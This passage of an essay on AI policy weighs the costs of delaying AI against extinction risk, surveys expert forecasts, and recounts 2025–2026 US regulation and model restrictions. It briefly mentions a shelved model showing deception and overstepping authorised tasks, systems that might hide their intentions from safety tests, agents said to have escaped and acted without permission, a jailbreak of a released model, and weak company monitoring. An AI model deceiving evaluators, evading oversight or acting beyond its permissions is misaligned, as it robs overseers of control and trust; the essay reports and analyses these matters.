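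Ball thinks the fourth reason may matter most. Once AI models can serve as weapons, the security agencies will want to control them, and may keep them from the public entirely. He points to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War in early 2026 as a first sign. Many libertarians share this fear and respond by denying that catastrophic risks exist, which he thinks will only briefly delay the state from stepping in. He would rather have sceptics of government write narrow rules before it does. He quotes Cowen's call for "perpetual interference" and wants private institutions to stand between the state and the leading laboratories.

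Ball does not believe that AI itself will try to kill or enslave people. A reader asked him why, since Hassabis, Hinton and others who know the technology well are worried, but in the essay he says only that he cannot prove a negative. A company can lose no more than it is worth, whether a criminal or the AI causes the damage, so if Ball came to think that AI might act on its own, his third reason would support stricter rules than he wants.

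Another reader agreed with Ball but feared that a government review of models before release, with no catastrophe yet to justify it, could become the full control that Ball is trying to prevent. The private institutions he proposes would carry the same risk, since the government would presumably decide which of them to recognise.

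## How likely is catastrophe, and what does delay cost?

Andreessen called it a form of murder to slow AI, while Yudkowsky wanted to stop it to save everyone's life. The same calculation bears on both claims. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay costs 60 million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of extinction by Δp, it saves Δp × 8.2 billion lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. It is therefore worthwhile only if

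Δp > 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73%

or about 0.7 percentage points. Here is what that means at three levels of risk:

| Chance of extinction without delay | Expected deaths | A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance below | Longest worthwhile delay, if it removed the whole risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 31 million | (never worthwhile) | Six months |
| 5% | 410 million | 4.3% | Almost seven years |
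| 50% | 4.1 billion | 49.3% | About 40 years |

The last delay is shorter than the roughly 68 years you get by dividing 4.1 billion by 60 million, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. Roughly half of them will have died anyway after about 40 years.

On these figures, someone who puts the risk below 1%, as Hanson does, has good reason to oppose any long delay. At 50%, almost any progress on safety justifies waiting. In between, the answer depends on how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Suppose researchers can remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A year's delay then cuts a 5% risk by half a percentage point, not quite enough to justify waiting, and a 50% risk by five points, about seven times what is needed. At that rate of progress, waiting is justified if the risk is above about 7%.

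### If AI saved only some of those lives

The assumption that AI would save everyone strongly favors the case for speed. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the break-even figure would also be a tenth as large, or 0.07 points.

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI's benefits. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. A year's delay that caused only those 1.15 million extra deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 7,000. Including cancer, heart disease and ageing would add a great deal to the total. But the same experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to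 be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, so even rapid progress would be far from ending death. Many panellists also doubted that new treatments would help much against tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing treatments.

The result also depends on whether one counts deaths or years of life. Many of the people who die each year are old. If AI gave everyone who dies in a year ten more years, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people, or 328 billion years in total. The break-even figure is then about 0.18 percentage points.

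### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people worry about AI, makes the most careful argument for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building it is dangerous too.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a well-behaved superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the machine kills everyone. Launching it now, instead of never, lengthens the average life if

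(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The limit drops quickly if the benefit is smaller. It is 33% if the machine would add 20 years to the average life, and 20% if it would add ten. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount future years by 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44%.

Since nobody has to choose between now and never, he also calculated how long to wait while safety improves. These are some of his results, without discounting:

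| Risk at the start | No safety progress | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | Launch at once | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 4.8 years |

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short delay. It converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths next year, more than three times the number he cites himself. The real death rate is lower because most people alive today are too young to die soon. If safety improves by 10% a year, his formula supports some delay at any risk above about 19%, but using the real death rate lowers that threshold to about 6%.

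Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it in their work. He would build such a system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that an early pause might achieve nothing and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Like one critic of the pause letter, he worries that AI would advance more suddenly once a pause ended.

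MIRI wants to stop development well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom's schedule puts the pause after the system is built, which works only if people can keep it under control and test it accurately. If the system hid its intentions, as Yudkowsky expects, the tests would find no problems and people would learn nothing from the pause.

A critic pointed out that, by the same formula, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement. The defence is that the simple model calculates only what lengthens the average life, not what anyone ought to accept. On LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing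 people is the correct view, but he thought it might be part of a correct view and so worth working out.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion when he counted everyone who might ever live. He estimated in *Astronomical Waste* that the cluster of galaxies around our own contains about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people. On these figures, every second of delay in settling the cluster means that more than ten trillion potential people never live.

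Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years forgoes a minute share of future lives, while extinction forgoes all of them. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same ratio, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. Counting only people now alive, the required reduction was about one part in 140.

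The answer changes even for someone who thinks people will never leave the Earth. If extinction would prevent just ten more generations of 8.2 billion people, about 90 billion lives are at stake, and the break-even figure falls from 0.7 percentage points to 0.07.

Some philosophers reply that nobody is harmed by never being born. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that people who hold this view have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

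The argument also gives little guidance about what to do. Nobody can tell whether a particular law would lower the risk by one part in a billion or raise it by the same amount, and a pause that backfired would do harm on the same enormous scale. Counting future generations makes it more important to choose correctly between a pause and a race, but it doesn't show which is safer.

In 2003 Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as one that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or ruins its potential. Accelerationists such as Verdon and bayeslord could accept his arithmetic and still welcome machines that replaced humanity, provided the machines had lives worth living. They would instead fear a future without such minds, which a permanent ban on AI might also bring about.

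### What forecasters and researchers expect

The 0.38% estimate comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions, and experts on various dangers. They estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

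The 5% estimate comes from a survey conducted in the autumn of 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences.

Opinions still differ in more recent surveys. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the LEAP panel estimated the risk separately for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people invited to a 2026 meeting on existential risk.

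| Who answered | When | What AI would do | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Cause human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Kill over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
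| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | (Question not limited to AI) Extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100 | 25% |

These people's estimates covered different outcomes. A disaster that killed exactly a tenth of humanity would kill 820 million people, so a year's delay would have to cut its probability by about 7 points, rather than 0.7, to be worthwhile. Several of the safety leaders distinguished extinction from a permanent loss of human power, which people could survive, and one put the chance of extinction below 10%. In the discussion below the survey, a commenter quoted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people then living, on average. On that guess, a 25% chance of takeover counts as a 12.5% risk in the break-even calculation.

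Wording also made a large difference. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other randomly chosen respondents about the same outcome caused by an inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. The averages, 16.2% and 19.4%, were well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

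The estimates also depended on who was asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard debate on AI gave a median of roughly 50% beforehand, on a question close to one that AI researchers had answered with 5%. The AI safety leaders had also mostly chosen their careers because they were worried. But AI researchers choose their careers too, and may be unusually hopeful about the technology. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. He also found the same disagreement that divides Andreessen and Yudkowsky, with one camp seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other seeing it as an agent they can't.

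Past accuracy would be a better guide, but so far it doesn't favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions whose outcomes were known. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38%, since they had underestimated AI more than the experts had. But both groups did about equally well over all the questions, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

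The surveys therefore leave a wide range of reasonable estimates, but they give little support to Yudkowsky's near-certainty and make it hard to treat the danger as negligible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in March 2026 put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, including about 3 percentage points from AI. At 3% or 5%, a year's delay that did not make AI much safer would lead to more deaths than it prevented, counting only people now alive and assuming that AI would save them all. If AI would save only a tenth of them, even a small gain in safety would justify the delay.

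AI researchers were divided about how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. They agreed much more about safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more.

### The evidence of 2026

AI has advanced much faster than most of these people expected. Respondents to a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues thought it would be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Two years later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. On 8 September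 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science (September 2026) in *Why would you ruin your career?* In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) calculated that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025.

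The forecasters most worried about speed have also moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", predicts when AI will take over the work of building AI. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence, an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, is much weaker than a finished proof, and they had expected rapid progress for years.

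Both camps could have predicted the mathematical results, since Andreessen had promised that AI would greatly extend human intelligence and Yudkowsky had warned that AI would surpass it. The results are evidence against people such as Caplan, who doubted that AI would become so capable, and they weaken Thiel's comparison with the internet of the 1990s. They also raise the stakes on both sides of the break-even calculation. A machine that can solve problems people could not is more likely to find cures, so a delay may mean more deaths. It is also more dangerous if it has the wrong goals, and the LEAP experts thought a catastrophe was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

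The evidence on danger is less direct, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question. One source is Anthropic's reports on its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend MIRI in 2012, co-wrote the report. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

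METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, reviewed that judgement in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe, not because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

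Optimists can fairly point out that outside reviewers with access to confidential material agreed that the present risk is low, though Yudkowsky would also have expected this, since he fears much more capable systems. METR's reason for agreeing also weakens the optimists' case. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they improve, and they improved unusually fast in 2026. The fact that AI has been harmless so far is therefore not enough reason to expect it to stay harmless.

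The clearest case of a company delaying a model is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

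The episode supports part of each side's argument. Yudkowsky had long said that developers would build systems whose behaviour they had not intended. Hanson had said that companies would look for misbehaviour and try to prevent it, and here a company did so at some disadvantage to itself. The episode is evidence against Andreessen's picture of AI as a tool that does only what its owners want, and equally against the claim that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible, although a delay of several weeks is a small test of that second claim. The tests that caught this model also do not show how many faults they miss, which matters most if a more capable model learns to recognise a test.

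The episode also shows how easily people can misuse the figure of 60 million deaths a year. Someone could use it to claim that OpenAI killed about 5 million people by holding GPT-6.1 Astra back for a month, but that model was not going to end death. The break-even figure of 0.7 points applies to delaying a machine that would end death, and most rules for AI companies would delay that machine by much less than they delay any one product.

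*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, fits neither camp. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will come slowly because people and organisations will be slow to adapt. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers people can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematics is the clearest example of a checkable task, since a computer can verify a proof, whereas a new drug needs years of trials in patients. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

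If they are right about the slow pace, which Andreessen now expects too, a year's delay in building models would cause far fewer than 60 million deaths. The dangers that depend on people adopting AI would also arrive more slowly, which would give governments and companies time to respond. Slow adoption would offer less protection against a system that acted without permission, as OpenAI's escaped agents did in 2026.

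## Would government control of AI be worse than the risk?

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify a delay may still not trust a government to impose one. Thiel fears a world state, but most libertarians who oppose AI rules make a more modest, testable claim about ordinary governments. They predict that the rules will favour large companies, concentrate power, and be hard to reverse.

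It would count against the claim if the rules cost large companies more than small ones, if officials could only apply published standards, or if politicians repealed rules that worked badly. American politicians tried enough different measures between 2023 and 2026 to provide some evidence.

### How a slowdown could make things worse

An example from the 2023 debate among libertarians on LessWrong puts numbers on the fear. Suppose that if governments stay out, advanced AI arrives in 10 years, with a 10% chance that someone has solved alignment by then. In that case a technology executive uses the AI to create a utopia. If governments slow AI down, it arrives in 20 years, and the chance of solving alignment doubles to 20%. But in 75% of those successes, the result is a dictatorship. The chance of a good outcome is then

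20% × (1 − 0.75) = 5%

The slowdown has made technical success twice as likely and a good future half as likely.

To see which numbers would reverse this, let p be the chance of solving alignment without the slowdown, q the chance with it, and d the share of successes that end in dictatorship when governments intervene. The slowdown is worthwhile if q × (1 − d) is greater than p, which means that

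d < 1 − p/q

| Chance of alignment without the slowdown | Chance with it | Slowdown is worthwhile if dictatorships follow fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 80% of successes |
| 10% | 20% | 50% of successes |
| 10% | 40% | 75% of successes |
| 50% | 60% | 17% of successes |
| 90% | 95% | 5% of successes |

Yudkowsky thinks humanity will almost certainly fail to align AI without a ban, so he can accept a large risk of tyranny in exchange for a small improvement in the odds. An optimist who expects alignment to succeed anyway has little to gain from a ban and should accept hardly any risk of tyranny to get one.

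The example also assumes that AI never leads to dictatorship if governments stay out. If more than half of the successes without a slowdown also ended in dictatorship, the good outcomes would fall below 5% and the slowdown would be the better option. People in the industry have worried about this. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to stop Demis Hassabis of DeepMind from creating an "AGI dictatorship".

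Finally, the calculation counts only good futures, so it treats life under a dictator as no better than extinction. If such a life is worth a fraction v of a good one, the slowdown scores 5% + 15% × v, which is higher than 10% when v is more than a third. Most people who have lived under dictators preferred it to being dead, but they could hope to outlive the regime. Someone who thinks an AI-backed tyranny would be permanent and terrible might give v a negative value, which makes the slowdown look even worse than in the original calculation.

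People who expect doom often dismiss worries about concentrated power, because nobody will hold power if everyone is dead. One critic answered with a different forecast, in which AI soon becomes as clever as Einstein and then stops improving. There would be no superintelligence to fear, but a government that kept such machines to itself would have an enormous advantage over its citizens. In that case, slowing everyone else down would only do harm.

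The 75% was invented for the sake of argument, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure, which should depend on the kind of intervention. Taking over the leading laboratories gives a government a powerful tool, whereas signing MIRI's treaty means giving up the right to build it. Actual American measures have been much milder than either.

### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first attempt to regulate the most advanced models. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, several times what GPT-4 had taken, and share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies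 report foreign customers who were training large models.

Trump had promised in his campaign to repeal the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was signed. The repeal clearly shows that an AI rule can be reversed, but this was an easy case because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. Repealing a statute would require a vote in Congress, and leaving a treaty without a dispute would be harder still.

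### California's two bills

California's legislature went further with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. In its final form, it had these main terms:

- A developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down.
- It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a cyberattack.
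- It had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The state's attorney general could sue, and a first violation that caused serious harm could cost up to a tenth of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered Musk's own AI company. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Dean Ball opposed it.

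This line-up fits poorly with Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers. If the bill was meant to protect large AI companies from small ones, the large companies should have supported it, but most opposed it. OpenAI's opposition is especially surprising because Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency only fifteen months earlier. OpenAI said it preferred a federal law. A less charitable explanation is that a company can ask for regulation in general so that it sounds reasonable when it opposes a particular bill.

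The $100 million threshold mostly resolved the investors' concern about compliance costs, but their argument about open models was stronger. Many start-ups build their products on these models, which they can download and modify for free. If Meta feared liability for what strangers did with its models, it might stop giving them away, and the start-ups would lose more than Meta did. The bill limited this danger by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model, but Meta would still have been responsible for cheaper changes.

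Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main official reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That limit protected small companies, so a bill that met his objection by covering small models would have favoured large companies much more.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, describe their safety tests when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require outside audits or give anyone the power to block a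 model.

Anthropic and Ball both endorsed SB 53. Ball had been impressed by AI's progress since SB 1047. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should regulate large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law largely spares the small companies that Andreessen was worried about. It may also be too weak to change what large companies do, since the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

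### The fight over state laws

Opponents of regulation responded by trying to stop states from passing such bills. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the measure would have removed nearly all state rules aimed at AI and put nothing in their place.

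On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Justen describes an unlikely alliance against it, in which Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul sided with the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once he had lost.

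Libertarians could reasonably support or oppose the proposed federal ban on state AI rules. A company that must obey fifty sets of rules needs more lawyers, which a start-up can't easily afford, and the ban would have reduced total regulation. But it would also have concentrated power in Washington. Bell had wanted legal systems to compete for customers, and fifty states come closer to that than one Congress does. The competition is imperfect, since California's law applies to a company that sells there even if it moves its offices to Texas.

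Republican leaders tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They wanted to add similar language to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Justen reports that more than 290 state legislators signed letters against the plan, and it failed too.

Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" rules, and told two federal agencies to work on national standards that would override state rules. A president can't cancel a state law by himself, and Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable". But the threat of lawsuits and lost money may discourage a legislature from regulating AI even if the government would lose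 in court.

LawAI had predicted that Congress would ban state AI laws only if it also passed some real federal rules. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a framework that would block state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the framework did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

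### The order of June 2026

Trump's policy on advanced models changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an order on testing such models and invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found that the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the postponed one. The main change seems to have been that the government would see a model 30 days early instead of 90.

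The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for AI companies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a company that makes such a model could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with anyone else, and would work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who got it next. Trump ruled out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

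Commentators disagreed about Trump's executive order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* presented it as a sign that accelerationists still controlled policy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) noted that Trump had rejected an "FDA for AI" but was building the tests such an agency would need. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the government could not lawfully require permits without an act of Congress or some existing legal power, and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried.

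Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing power and sent Anthropic a directive under the export-control rules, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, which has the same abilities but stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

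According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen the technique expose only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that hardly any company could release a new model if officials applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not check the government's side because officials had not published their evidence.

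Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, and that it had refused. The jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic but also a maker of its own AI models.

The Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. On 30 June it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. At the same time, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government future models to test before release, assign staff to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common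 scale for jailbreak severity.

### OpenAI's turn

By then the government had also intervened with OpenAI. In late June two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly phoned Altman and warned him not to release it without approval (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI launched the model to about 20 partners on 26 June, and officials had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

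The wider release came on 9 July, after government testing and more meetings. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead, a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Few observers believed this. Ball had called the June order a licensing system in disguise when Trump signed it, and he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that events had proved him right. He added that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence, including the officials who were in effect granting them. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. His longer piece for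 the Center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step amounted to a licence, but that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, no company could treat a government request as optional.

Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) complained about the secrecy, and Conner was still asking in October which models the framework covered.

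### Did the rules favour large companies?

| Measure | Who had to comply | Could officials stop a release? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, and cloud companies | No | Trump repealed it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million | Only by suing | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Mainly developers earning over $500 million a year | No | In force since January 2026 |
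| Order of June 2026 | Nobody, officially | Officially not, but they restricted three models that month | Framework complete but secret |

The laws and orders that politicians wrote fit the prediction badly, because they all targeted the largest developers and mostly left small ones alone. Even the secret framework does not cover open models, which Andreessen had expected rules to crush, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Part of the reason is practical. An adviser quoted in the article said a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

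This isn't enough to refute the theory of capture. A large company may prefer no law to one that hurts its rivals more than itself, so the opposition to SB 1047 does not prove that the bill would have been good for competition. Capture also tends to develop slowly, as an agency's staff come to depend on the companies they supervise, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Biden's order did not last long, SB 1047 never took effect, and the 2026 framework is secret, so there is little evidence of what any of them cost large or small companies.

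The informal system of 2026 looks more like regulatory capture than any of the laws do. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions, a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a start-up. Anthropic is writing standards for jailbreaks with three of the richest companies in the world, and hopes they will become "systematic rules for the whole industry". The trusted partners who got Mythos and GPT-5.6 first had weeks to use tools that their competitors could not buy. None of this required the AI companies to conspire, and Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the restrictions that led to it.

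### Who used the power?

The evidence better supports the fear of arbitrary power. Under SB 1047, a company could have worked out from its own accounts whether the law applied to it. Under the June order, the NSA decides using a classified test, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without publishing any test. Hayek thought a free society could live with rules announced in advance, which bind officials as well as citizens, but not with officials who decide each case as they like.

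Anthropic also had reason to suspect a personal motive. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, quoted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later suggest that officials were also worried about hacking. But when officials keep their reasons secret, outsiders cannot tell a security measure from a punishment. Conner imagined a president who let one party's national committee use the best model before an election and kept it from the other party.

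Libertarians had expected activists worried about AI, and officials sympathetic to them, to bring in licensing. Licensing came instead from an administration that had repealed Biden's AI order, tried to forbid state AI laws, and had many allies who opposed AI regulation. The administration used existing export powers, so it needed no new AI law. This supports Ball's view that blocking safety laws would not keep security agencies from taking control of powerful models.

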